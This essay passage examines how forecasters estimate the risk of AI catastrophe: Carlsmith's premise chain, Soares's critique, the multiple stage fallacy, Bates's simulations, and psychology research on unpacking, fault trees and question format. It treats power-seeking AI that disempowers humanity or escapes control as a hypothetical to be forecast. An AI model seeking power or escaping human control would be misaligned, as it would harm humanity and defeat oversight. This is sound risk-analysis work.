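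The series therefore collects all four numbers needed for the check at the start of this section, four times. If the crowd's answers don't combine to its forecast for extinction, its forecasts are inconsistent, but this doesn't necessarily mean that anyone reasoned badly. Different users may answer different questions, and some may have answered before an important piece of news and others after it.

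### Why a good answer is so hard to recognize

A condition can be evidence of danger without causing it. McCaslin and colleagues deliberately allowed such conditions because they were looking for warning signs, but this makes the answers risky to use for policy. For example, the experts said that their estimate of extinction risk would rise to 1.4 times its current level if developers shut down an AI after it sought power. The estimate rises because the event would reveal that such systems exist, even though shutting one down is surely better than leaving it on. A law against such shutdowns would make the event less likely but increase the danger.

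The answers to the last question in the table are even stranger. If no AI is both highly general and apparently aligned by 2070, the superforecasters would on average lower their estimate by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suspect the superforecasters took this as a sign that there would be no highly general AI at all. In the other project, one of the most informative events for each group was a change of mind among its own peers, which could hardly cause a catastrophe by itself.

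The same problem affects scenario breakdowns by policy. Lifland gives a 28% risk of takeover if the United States attempts the deal with China described in AI 2040. Leaders who attempt such a deal probably already take the risk seriously, and their attitude may account for some of the lower risk. Forcing the same deal on reluctant leaders might reduce the risk by less than the difference between 28% and 75%.

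Scoring conditional forecasts is even harder, because if an event doesn't happen by its deadline, nobody can check the forecasts that assumed it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying their participants again once the 2030 questions have answers, to see whether people update as they said they would. That would be a useful test of how well forecasters predict their own reactions, but it wouldn't show whether they are right about AI.

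Another problem with extinction questions is that a forecaster who wrongly says 0% will never face the consequences. On a betting market, a contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless to its owner, so its price should be near zero whatever the risk. Reputation adds little incentive to be accurate when the deadline is 2100. Forecasters' records on other subjects don't make up for this, because most of the evidence that superforecasters are accurate comes from questions about the next two years. In one large comparison, the average question was open for 214 days.

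Finally, a shared list of questions assumes that people divide up the future in the same way. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, an essay that discusses the project by Rosenberg and colleagues, argues that people who disagree often see the world differently to begin with. In that project, for example, many skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The skeptics also doubted that arguments with several theoretical steps help much with forecasting, so a premise chain may not persuade them even if they can't find a faulty premise.

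## Does multiplying premises push estimates down?

Some of Carlsmith's critics think that dividing the argument into steps and multiplying their probabilities makes catastrophe look much less likely than it is.

Multiplying the premises' probabilities doesn't in itself bias the estimate, because the chain rule is a theorem. But the result will be too low if people give marginal probabilities where the rule requires conditional ones, if they are reluctant to give probabilities near 100%, or if catastrophe can happen without some of the listed steps.

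### Forgetting what the earlier steps reveal

Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the dangerous one, each of six steps toward catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening, and in the safe one, each has a 40% chance. An estimator who doesn't know which world this is will give each step, taken by itself, the average of 65%. Multiplying six of these marginal probabilities gives

0.65⁶ = 7.5%.

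A scenario breakdown gives the true total:

50% × 0.9⁶ + 50% × 0.4⁶ = 26.6% + 0.2% = 26.8%.

The 65% is right for the first step but too low for every later one. Each step has a 90% chance of happening in the dangerous world and a 40% chance in the other, so if the first step happens, the chance that this is the dangerous world rises from 50% to 69%. The chance of the second step is then 69% × 90% + 31% × 40%, or 75%.

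| Step | Chance of the dangerous world, given the earlier steps | Chance of this step, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 69% | 75% | 48.5% |
| 3 | 84% | 82% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 92% | 86% | 34.1% |
| 5 | 96% | 88% | 30.0% |
| 6 | 98% | 89% | 26.8% |

With only two steps, the same mistake would give 42% instead of 48.5%. Over six steps it removes almost three quarters of the risk.

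Multiplying marginal probabilities can also make an estimate too high. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, AI systems are clumsy, with a 90% chance of causing an obvious accident and a 10% chance of escaping human control. In the other, they are subtle, and those chances are reversed. Each event has a marginal probability of 50%, so multiplying gives a 25% chance of both. But the chance of both is 9% in either world, so the estimate is almost three times too high.

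Carlsmith didn't make this mistake in its crude form, since each of his premises assumes the earlier ones. Critics dispute whether he raised the later probabilities far enough. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that Carlsmith's probability is too low for the step from a trillion dollars of damage to the disempowerment of humanity. Soares thinks that few systems would be capable enough to do the damage and yet too weak to kill everyone. If he is right, a forecaster who assumes the damage has happened should expect disempowerment to follow.

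Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic and had been thinking about revising his number to allow for more correlation between the two steps. But he still expected that a bad enough failure, such as a rogue system killing 50 million people before anyone stopped it, would bring strict limits on AI. Soares doubts that such a survivable disaster would occur, and he expects governments to waste most warnings, as he thinks they wasted the warning from the coronavirus pandemic. A large failure would be evidence that AI is dangerous, but it would also give people a reason to act, and the right conditional probability depends on which effect is larger.

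Premises can also be correlated because the forecaster is unsure whom to believe. Carlsmith thought the technical difficulty of alignment had little to do with when advanced AI arrives or how well governments respond. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, is pessimistic about most of these questions, and someone who saw him proved right about the first few would have reason to trust him on the rest. Carlsmith named this as one possible link between his premises, along with a sudden takeoff in AI abilities and general incompetence in society.

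He proposes making the common cause a separate premise. The estimator must then also count catastrophes that happen without that cause, so the chain becomes partly a scenario breakdown. In the six-step example, an estimator who first asks whether this is the dangerous world cannot make the mistake.

### Numbers that drift toward the middle

The wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy* describes a kind of argument to which Yudkowsky gave that name. A writer lists the stages an outcome must pass through, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. The alleged problem is that this can make almost any claim look unlikely, including true ones. People tend to choose middling probabilities, and even someone who knows that the probabilities must be conditional may hesitate to write down 97%. Adding stages therefore drives the total toward zero, and someone who wants a low answer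 will be tempted to add more.

Soares argues that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, their overall estimate will drift toward 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these two figures, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects this drift.

Splitting a step into parts shouldn't change the overall estimate. If a step has a 90% chance and an estimator divides it into three, the parts need to average about 97%. Giving each part 90% would lower the product to 73%. Soares suggests that conditional probabilities should eventually become so extreme that further splitting makes no difference. He adds that the future usually surprises people, so if the first steps on a list come true, whoever wrote it probably understood something. The remaining steps then deserve more confidence.

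The standard example of the fallacy is the election forecaster Nate Silver's estimate, in August 2015, that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame. He explained, in a passage reprinted in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), that assuming a 50% chance of surviving each stage gives 2%. The exact product is 1.6%.

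By late March 2016, Trump had survived four stages. Silver's original numbers implied a 25% chance of surviving the last two, but prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%. The wiki entry suggests that this meant roughly 80% for winning enough delegates and 90% for then getting through the convention. Trump won so many delegates that there was no fight at the convention, so the sixth stage was unnecessary.

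Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* calls the choice of six stages arbitrary and says it was a mistake to assume they were independent. But it also points out that improbable things happen all the time, so Trump's victory doesn't prove the forecast wrong. An event with a 2% probability happens, on average, once in fifty tries.

Silver took a similar view of his own forecast in May 2016. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he wrote that it is hard to judge a probabilistic forecast from a single event, but he still thought he had been overconfident. The post *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes him as saying that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. Fortune (2016) reports that he had reached 12% or 13% by early January. Six equal stages would each need a probability of 68% to 73% to give 10% to 15% overall. By Silver's own reckoning,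 then, moderately higher stage probabilities would have corrected the forecast, and Trump would still have been unlikely to win.

Someone who had found 2% and 12% equally credible as estimates of Trump's chances should, after his victory, consider 12% six times as credible. His victory is therefore evidence against the 2% estimate, but it is much weaker evidence against multiplying stages, because Silver could have guessed 2% without using stages at all. Silver thought that most of the problem may have been that he relied on educated guesses instead of a statistical model.

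The comparison in March is more revealing because it concerns the conditional probabilities themselves. But market prices also reflected how easily Trump had survived the first four stages, not just the fact that he had. If Silver had used 75% for the last two stages together but kept 50% for each of the first four, his total would still have been only 4.7%. His forecast was low mostly because of the early stages, where there was little to condition on.

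Silver also warned against learning too much from the episode, a mistake he had made before. During the previous election, he had criticized experts for dismissing another outsider, Herman Cain, who soon dropped out. Silver said he "over-learned" that lesson and became the overconfident expert when Trump ran.

Yudkowsky goes much further and calls the multi-stage approach "a doomed methodology". The second of his two examples of its failure is an estimate of whether cryonics would work, which can't yet be checked against a result. (Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them.) Kaufman, who made the estimate, denies in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he was looking for a low answer. He wanted cryonics to work, chose a threshold before building his model and would have signed up if the result had exceeded it. He thinks that working through the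 steps is useful when there is little other evidence, and that it protects against the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long things take and how much can go wrong.

Two memorable cases can't show whether long chains usually give totals that are too low. That would require comparing many chains with what happened, and preferably with direct estimates of the same events. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) contrasts Yudkowsky's point with a familiar error in the other direction, failing to multiply the steps at all. Ten independent steps with a 90% chance each have only a 35% chance of all succeeding, but a person who looks at ten likely steps may easily expect more.

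Carlsmith's numbers give a little evidence that his estimates didn't simply drift toward 50%. His six premises have a geometric average probability of 61%, and the three in the shorter version have one of 36%. If he had simply chosen numbers near 50%, the three-premise estimate would have been about eight times as high as the six-premise one, but the two are almost equal. However, he was trying to make the versions agree, so one could still have been pulled toward 50% and the other adjusted to match. Soares tried both versions and got 77% with three premises and 69% with six, although he knew about the problem and was trying to avoid it.

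Carlsmith accepts the danger but rejects the idea that fewer steps are always better. Some claims need many things to happen, and leaving such a claim whole can hide how many. One of his examples is being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. If someone gave that a high probability because it is a single claim, separating the parts would reveal the mistake. He wants to divide an argument where its parts are really distinct, and he considers three premises close to the minimum for the AI risk argument: advanced AI arrives, aligning it is a real problem, and humanity fails to solve it and loses.

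### Catastrophes that skip a step

More accurate probabilities for the premises won't fix an estimate if the chain leaves out some of the ways to reach its conclusion. Soares's estimate for catastrophe was higher than the product of his probabilities for Carlsmith's conditions, partly because he expected some disasters to violate one of them in a strange or surprising way. Carlsmith allowed only a percentage point or two for such cases.

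Carlsmith argued that a catastrophe would be hard to get without most of his premises. Any catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 requires that such AI be feasible by then. It also practically requires enormous damage, the disempowerment of humanity, and a bad result. A disaster could still happen if either of the other two premises were false. People might build the systems without strong incentives to do so, or they might get alignment wrong even if it was fairly easy. Carlsmith doubted that such cases make up close to half of the total risk. If they made up half, his original estimate would double to about 10%.

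In Carlsmith's 2021 numbers, 13 of every 100 futures have systems that are feasible to build but weak incentives to build them. In another 31, the incentives are strong but alignment is not very difficult. These 44 futures would need an average risk of about 12% to add five catastrophes per hundred futures. That is about half the 25% risk in futures where all of his first three premises hold. A reader who thinks weak incentives or easy alignment would only halve the risk should roughly double Carlsmith's total. Carlsmith himself allows only one or two percentage points for these 44 futures, which implies an average risk of about 2% to 5%.

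Soares's broader objection is to listing requirements for catastrophe rather than for survival. In Carlsmith's chain, catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, so humanity is safe if any one of them fails to happen, which makes survival look easy. Restating the premises as six ways to be saved, as Carlsmith did in his appendix, doesn't change this, because middling probabilities still push the chance of survival toward 63 in 64 and the chance of catastrophe toward 1 in 64.

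Soares thinks that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. As an illustration, he supposes that humanity will live to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is pretty easy, and researchers are competent and take alignment seriously. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might choose

50% × 75% × 60% = 22.5%

for survival, and so 77.5% for catastrophe. These aren't his own numbers. His point is that the same modest probabilities lead to optimism or despair depending on which side has to satisfy the whole list.

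Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival needs all three conditions. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If meeting all three conditions guarantees survival, and humanity also survives in half of the futures that lack at least one of them, the chance of survival is 22.5% + 77.5% × 50%, or 61%. Like the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues, Soares's chain can leave out routes to survival. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which people add up many possible routes to an event and overestimate its probability.

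Soares recommends making a chain for each side and reconciling the two. If a chain leaves out some routes to its outcome, its total is a minimum for that outcome. Someone who accepted both sets of numbers as minimums would conclude that the risk of catastrophe is at least 5% and the chance of survival at least 22.5%, which puts the risk between 5% and 77.5%. They would still have to decide what happens in the futures that neither chain describes.

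Lifland made a similar objection in his review of Carlsmith's report. He compared the problem to a strategy board game, in which good players aim for positions from which they will probably win. For AI, such a position might be one where the main powers have agreed to slow down, or where aligned systems prevent anyone from deploying a dangerous one. He thought estimators should ask how likely humanity is to reach such a position, because asking how a catastrophe might unfold leads people to imagine how one particular AI system might take over.

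The difference matters when many people can build dangerous systems. Suppose 20 companies and governments each have an independent 95% chance of avoiding disaster. The chance that all 20 avoid it is only 36%. Lifland argued that very high probabilities for some premises might therefore be justified, even though they feel overconfident.

Carlsmith agreed that humanity needs to reach a state in which nobody deploys AI that disempowers people, and that his report could have emphasized this more. But he resisted broadening the target to a good future, because estimating the chance of one would mean considering the misuse of aligned AI, disappointing outcomes without an obvious catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland replied that one can ask which situations would be stable enough to avoid obvious catastrophes without asking whether they would be ideal. In that form, Lifland's question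 concerns the same event as Carlsmith's.

### Froolow's distributions

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay posted under the name Froolow, Bates argues that multiplication should lead people to *lower* estimates than they usually give. He entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. The fund's central estimate was a 15% chance of catastrophe if advanced AI is invented. Bates argued that the best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%.

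Bates first searched forum archives for models with a probability for each step. He found eleven, Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it, which all used the same six steps. Any route to disaster that Carlsmith had left out was therefore probably missing from all eleven. Bates adapted the steps to the Future Fund's question by removing the 2070 deadline, assuming that advanced AI is invented, and excluding cases in which people deliberately use it to cause a catastrophe. He then surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert.

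| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Average, all | Average, experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use advanced AI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AI is initially much harder to build than misaligned AI that looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI meets situations that give it the power to cause a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
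| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the averages** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **Direct estimate of the whole risk** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

The bottom two rows are a small test of whether chains lower estimates. The product is about a fifth below the direct estimate for the whole group and about a quarter below it for the experts, a much smaller gap than Soares's argument might suggest. However, people who answer both kinds of question in one survey may try to make their answers match.

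Some of the gap may also come from averaging before multiplying. If one respondent gives each of six steps 90% and another gives each 40%, their overall probabilities are 53% and 0.4%, which average 26.8%. Multiplying their average answers gives 7.5%. So the product of a group's averages can be too low even if every member reasons perfectly.

Bates got from 18.7% to 1.6% by using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilizations if there should be so many. For each of the six steps, he separately drew one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the six answers. He repeated this 5,000 times, which gave a distribution of overall probabilities rather than a single number.

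A single low answer can make the whole product small. After four draws of 60% and one of 10%, the running total is 1.3%, and even a draw of 100% on the last step can't raise it. About half of the simulated totals were below 3%, and about 5% were at least 50%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is very low, though he also gave the pessimistic reading that if we don't, the risk is much higher than people expected. He stressed that these conclusions depend on treating the catastrophe as a series of coin tosses that must all come up heads.

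Bates's 1.6% is approximately the geometric mean of the odds. To get the exact figure, he would have had to multiply together the odds from all the simulations, take the 5,000th root and convert the result back to a probability, but his computer couldn't calculate the exact root. In the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, a commenter objected that the geometric mean isn't the right number for someone deciding how to bet. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The overall probability is 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. The commenter recommended the ordinary mean of Bates's simulations, which was 9.65%. Bates replied that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and that the shape of the distribution mattered more than any single figure.

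The commenter was right about the probability, by the law of total probability. But when the draws are independent, the mean of the products should equal the product of the ordinary means, apart from random variation, and 9.65% is well below the 18.7% that Bates's table gives. One likely explanation is that he had also averaged the survey answers as odds, which raises averages that are already above 50% when a few people are nearly certain.

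The independent draws are a problem because they remove the correlation between the steps. A single simulation can combine a pessimist's answer on alignment with an optimist's answer on containment, although hardly anyone may hold both views. Bates acknowledged a similar problem in one of his side calculations, which multiplied the odds from Carlsmith and his reviewers by 1.5. He wrote that if Carlsmith had meant any of his estimates to be correlated, this calculation had broken the correlation.

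If we keep each imaginary respondent's answers together, half of the simulated totals are 53%, from the respondent at 90%, and half are 0.4%, from the one at 40%. If we mix the answers at random, more than three quarters of the totals fall between 2% and 11%, and the mean drops from 26.8% to 7.5%. Mixing makes both very safe and very dangerous worlds look rarer than the respondents believe. The geometric mean of the odds changes much less, from 6.4% to 4.8%, so a correlation that more than triples the overall probability would barely change Bates's headline figure.

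A simple alternative is to multiply each respondent's six answers and then average the 42 products. This keeps each person's views together, and if their answers are properly conditional on the earlier steps, each product already accounts for how one step makes the next more or less likely.

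## Does listing scenarios push estimates up?

People usually give an event a higher total probability once someone has listed the ways it could happen. Scenario breakdowns may therefore make estimates too high, the opposite of the fault in long premise chains. Most of the evidence concerns familiar subjects such as causes of death and car trouble, so it can suggest which way a list of AI scenarios will move an estimate, but not how far.

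### Longer descriptions, higher probabilities

The psychologists Tversky and Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description brings some evidence to mind, and they call the strength of that evidence its support. If s(A) and s(B) are the supports for two rival descriptions, the judged probability of A is

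s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

People usually judge an event more likely when its description lists the specific ways it could happen, because the list reminds them of possibilities they had overlooked and makes others more vivid. Their estimate can rise further if they judge each possibility separately and add up the results.

In one of their experiments, Stanford students estimated the chance that a randomly selected death in the United States was from natural causes. Students who considered natural causes as a whole gave 58% on average. Others gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. Both groups were estimating the chance of the same event, so the extra 15 points came from unpacking natural causes into separate categories.

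The theory also predicts that the judged probability of an event falls when the alternative is unpacked. Suppose AI catastrophe has a support of 1 and survival has a support of 3, so the judged probability of catastrophe is 1 / 4, or 25%. If dividing catastrophe into takeover, misuse, war and other causes raises its support to 1.5, its probability rises to 1.5 / 4.5, or 33%. If instead dividing survival into technical limits, treaties, successful alignment and so on raises its support to 4.5, the probability of catastrophe falls to 1 / 5.5, or 18%. Dividing both brings the probability of catastrophe back to 1.5 / 6, or 25%.

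Christiano's list divides the bad outcomes into separate scenarios and leaves the good ones as whatever remains. This arrangement should raise the total estimate of risk the most. We don't know whether it raised his, since he may have settled on his overall view before listing the scenarios.

Tversky and Koehler found that when there are only two possibilities, people's estimates for them add up to roughly 100%. For example, someone who gives catastrophe a 25% chance will usually give survival about 75%. But the 25% might still change if either possibility were split into specific scenarios.

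Later experiments found the unpacking effect in judgments about financial audits, faulty products, trial verdicts and medical outcomes. In the medical case, listing the ways a patient might survive made survival seem more likely. The effect is larger for probabilities than for frequencies, such as the number of deaths per year. This is a problem for AI forecasting, because a catastrophe that can happen only once has no frequency, so forecasters have to estimate its probability.

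However, Steven Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that unpacking can lower an estimate if the listed examples are unusual. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than to death from disease. They probably judged the whole category by the weak examples listed. A list of AI catastrophes that began with a revolt of household robots could have the same effect.

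### Out of sight, out of the estimate

A list can also lower an estimate by leaving things out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees*, using a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. Engineers use such diagrams, called fault trees, to work out how a complex system could fail. Some students saw six named causes and a category for all other problems, while others saw only three of those causes and the catch-all category. Each student divided 100 starting failures among the categories on their diagram.

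| Cause | Full diagram (93 people) | First short diagram (29) | Second short diagram (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | not listed |
| Starting system | 20% | not listed | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | not listed |
| Ignition system | 14% | not listed | 34% |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% | not listed |
| Mischief | 5% | not listed | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |
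| **What "all other problems" should have received** | **8%** | **47%** | **61%** |

The bottom row adds the omitted causes to "all other problems", using the answers of people who saw the full diagram. Those people gave 39 points to the causes omitted from the first short diagram. Among people who saw the short diagram, "all other problems" gained only 6 of those points, and the rest went to the causes still shown.

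Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience made the same mistake. They gave the residual category 22% when it should have received 44%. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics transferred about 16 of the 38 missing percentage points, a much larger share than the students who saw the same short diagram. But only 29 mechanics took part, so the difference is uncertain.

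A later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still didn't fully adjust for what was missing. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), Russo and Kolzow compared the explanations that people fail to think of unlisted causes, that they are unsure which category a cause belongs to, and that their answers depend on how far they believe the experimenter's cover story. They concluded that failing to think of causes broadly threatens estimates of this kind, and that unclear categories can make the problem worse.

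Forecasters will therefore probably give a residual scenario too little weight, so adding one to an AI estimate is not enough. In the AI safety survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, the average respondent gave 25% to "other". If these researchers underestimated the unlisted causes as badly as the mechanics did, the right figure would be about 50%. This figure is only an illustration, because the experimenters knew which causes they had removed from the diagram, while nobody knows what is missing from a list of AI catastrophes.

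The missing items may include events that would cause several of the listed ones at once. Slovic and colleagues mention a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together. An analyst who had listed a separate equipment failure for each system would have missed the fire.

The fault-tree experiments also suggest that people estimate a lower total risk when fewer causes are listed. In a second study, people who saw a short diagram gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start than people who saw the full one. Someone who asks for p(doom) after describing one route to catastrophe may therefore get a lower answer than someone who describes six.

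### The pull toward equal shares

A forecaster who must divide 100% among six cases and knows little about any of them might start by giving each one sixth. In 2005 Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argued in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* that people start from such equal shares, then adjust too little for what they know. The probability people assign to an event therefore depends on how many cases the questioner has listed, a bias called partition dependence. The bias was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but Fox and Clemen found it even among leading decision analysts.

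The wording of a question can by itself suggest a partition. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* gives the example of asking whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day of the week. This may bring to mind two cases, hotter or not, and a starting probability of one half. If the question is instead which day will be hottest, a person may think of seven cases and start from one seventh.

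The model in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* combines the support for an event with a term for the prior belief in equal shares. A simplified version is

judged probability = w × considered belief + (1 − w) × equal share

where w is the weight people put on what they actually believe. The table shows what happens to a forecaster whose considered belief in catastrophe is 20% and whose w is 70%. Both numbers are invented.

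| Cases on the list | Equal share for catastrophe | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 catastrophe, 1 good outcome | 50% | 29% |
| 5 catastrophes, 1 good outcome | 83% | 39% |
| 1 catastrophe, 5 good outcomes | 17% | 19% |
| 5 catastrophes, 5 good outcomes | 50% | 29% |

Requiring a forecaster's answers to add up to 100% makes the forecaster coherent but doesn't remove the bias, because the answers on every list already add up to 100%. The fault-tree experiment shows this too, because its instructions told people to make their answers sum to 100.

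Even a direct question has two cases, catastrophe and no catastrophe, so the equal share is 50%. In this model, someone whose considered belief is 1% would answer about 16%, and someone at 90% would answer 78%. A single overall judgment is therefore not a neutral standard for measuring the bias of a longer list.

Each step of a premise chain also has two cases: it happens or it doesn't. Soares thinks Carlsmith's total is too low because the estimate for every step drifts toward 50%. The same habit can lower the product of a long chain and raise the sum of a long list of catastrophes.

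A tendency to divide the failures evenly can't fully explain the fault-tree results. Students who saw the first short diagram should have given the residual category 47%, but they gave it 14%. Dividing evenly among the four categories would have lowered their answer no further than 25%. The mechanics' answer was also below 25%. Both groups seem to have forgotten or discounted the missing causes.

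Clarke and colleagues' survey may show some partition dependence. Three of its six explanations were about misaligned AI, so an equal split would give them 50% in total, exactly what the median respondent gave them. If the survey had combined those three into one, an equal split among the resulting four explanations would have given misaligned AI 25%. The match may be a coincidence, since individual answers were far from equal and there are good reasons to think misaligned AI accounts for about half of the danger. But the layout of the question could also have produced the 50%, which matters to a forecaster using it as a weight.

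Fischhoff and colleagues similarly found that dividing one branch of the fault tree in two made that cause seem more important. Adding detail to a branch without dividing it had only a small effect. This suggests that the number of headings in a list of AI scenarios matters more than the number of words under each one.

### Detailed stories

Some experiments, however, have found that adding detail has large effects. In 1983 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a fictional woman named Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. When they asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85% of people chose the feminist bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

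Tversky and Kahneman also tested people who attended a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group gave an average estimate of 0.14% for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave an average of 0.47% for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The invasion made the story easier to believe because it supplied a reason for the break, even though every extra condition makes a story less likely.

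A reader of AI 2027 could make the same mistake by judging its race ending more likely than the plain claim that AI will take over by 2030, even though that claim also covers every other route to a takeover.

The format of an argument may therefore matter as much as its content. If a writer presents Carlsmith's six premises as a story, each step may seem to follow from the last, and readers may find the whole more convincing than the conclusion stated alone. In a table that multiplies the premises' probabilities, each premise lowers the total.

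Psychologists disagree about what the conjunction fallacy shows. Gigerenzer (1991) argues that most of the supposed errors in this line of research don't violate probability theory. On one long-standing view, probabilities are frequencies, so the theory doesn't apply to an individual case like Linda's. Others suggest that people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. That could explain some of the answers about Linda, but it is a less natural explanation for the forecasters' estimates, because each group saw only one version of the question.

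Asking for frequencies reduces the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked people about a health survey of adult men. When they asked for percentages, 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made the mistake. People forecasting AI risk can do something similar by imagining 100 possible futures and counting the catastrophes, though they still have to decide what those futures contain.

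### Does breaking up a judgment make it more accurate?

A higher total can be more accurate. In the causes-of-death experiment, the students who judged natural causes as a whole gave an estimate of 58%, while the estimates from those who judged the parts separately added up to 73%. Both figures were too low, but the second was closer to the truth. According to the statistics in Slovic and colleagues' chapter, disease caused about 92% of the American deaths due to disease, accidents, homicide or suicide.

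If the students had unpacked unnatural deaths instead, the estimate would have moved in the wrong direction. An estimate of 58% for natural causes leaves 42% for unnatural ones, which is already about five times too high. Listing accidents, homicides and suicides should raise it further. Someone who wants to correct an AI estimate by unpacking it would first have to know whether it was too low.

The fault-tree results don't show which estimates were more accurate either. The "correct" figures were the answers of people who saw the full diagram, so the comparison shows only that the groups were inconsistent with each other. The best diagram might have had more or fewer branches.

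In 1994, MacGregor and Armstrong reported on tests of breakdowns against known answers. People estimated very large, uncertain quantities more accurately when they broke them into parts and multiplied, but doing this for more ordinary quantities often made the estimates worse. The risk of an AI catastrophe is uncertain, but breaking it into parts helps only if people know more about the parts than about the whole. It isn't clear that anyone has better information about the chance that a trillion-dollar AI disaster leads to human disempowerment than about the chance of disempowerment itself.

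Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert prediction, asked specialists to work through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that the exercise tended to make their forecasts worse, because they gave too much probability to too many scenarios. Open-minded experts were usually the better forecasters, but their forecasts worsened the most. They found it easy to see how each scenario could come true, and their probabilities added up to well over 100%.

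Scaling such answers back to 100% corrects the sum, but a scenario that received too much attention will still have too large a share. Scenario exercises may still help people prepare for surprises, but Tetlock's results are a reason to be careful about asking for probabilities right afterward.

### Percentages and odds

No published experiment seems to have varied the list of scenarios for an AI catastrophe while keeping the event the same, so the predictions above rest on studies of other subjects. However, there is direct evidence that the form of a question can change estimates of extinction risk enormously.

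It comes from research connected with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters forecast and debated threats to humanity from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarizes the results. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public, first asking for estimates as percentages. In a follow-up survey, it showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, such as a 1 in 2 chance of tails on a coin toss and a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, before asking for estimates in the form "1 in X".

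| Group and format | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts, percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Public, percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public, "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

For extinction caused by AI, the public's median estimate was 600,000 times as high when people answered in percentages as when they answered in odds. By comparison, the median estimates of experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of about eight.

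The follow-up does not establish that people really believe the lower number, because it changed both the format and the examples, and several of the new examples were extremely unlikely. Someone who had just read about lightning and the chance that a newborn baby becomes president (1 in 10 million) might choose a very large X for that reason alone. In the discussion of the results, one reader proposed separating the two influences by giving some people rare examples as percentages and others common examples as odds, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

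Asking for a percentage can also push estimates up. Most percentages people meet in daily life lie between 5% and 95%, and 1% can feel like the smallest sensible answer. A person who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might write 1%, when "1 in a million" would express the thought better.

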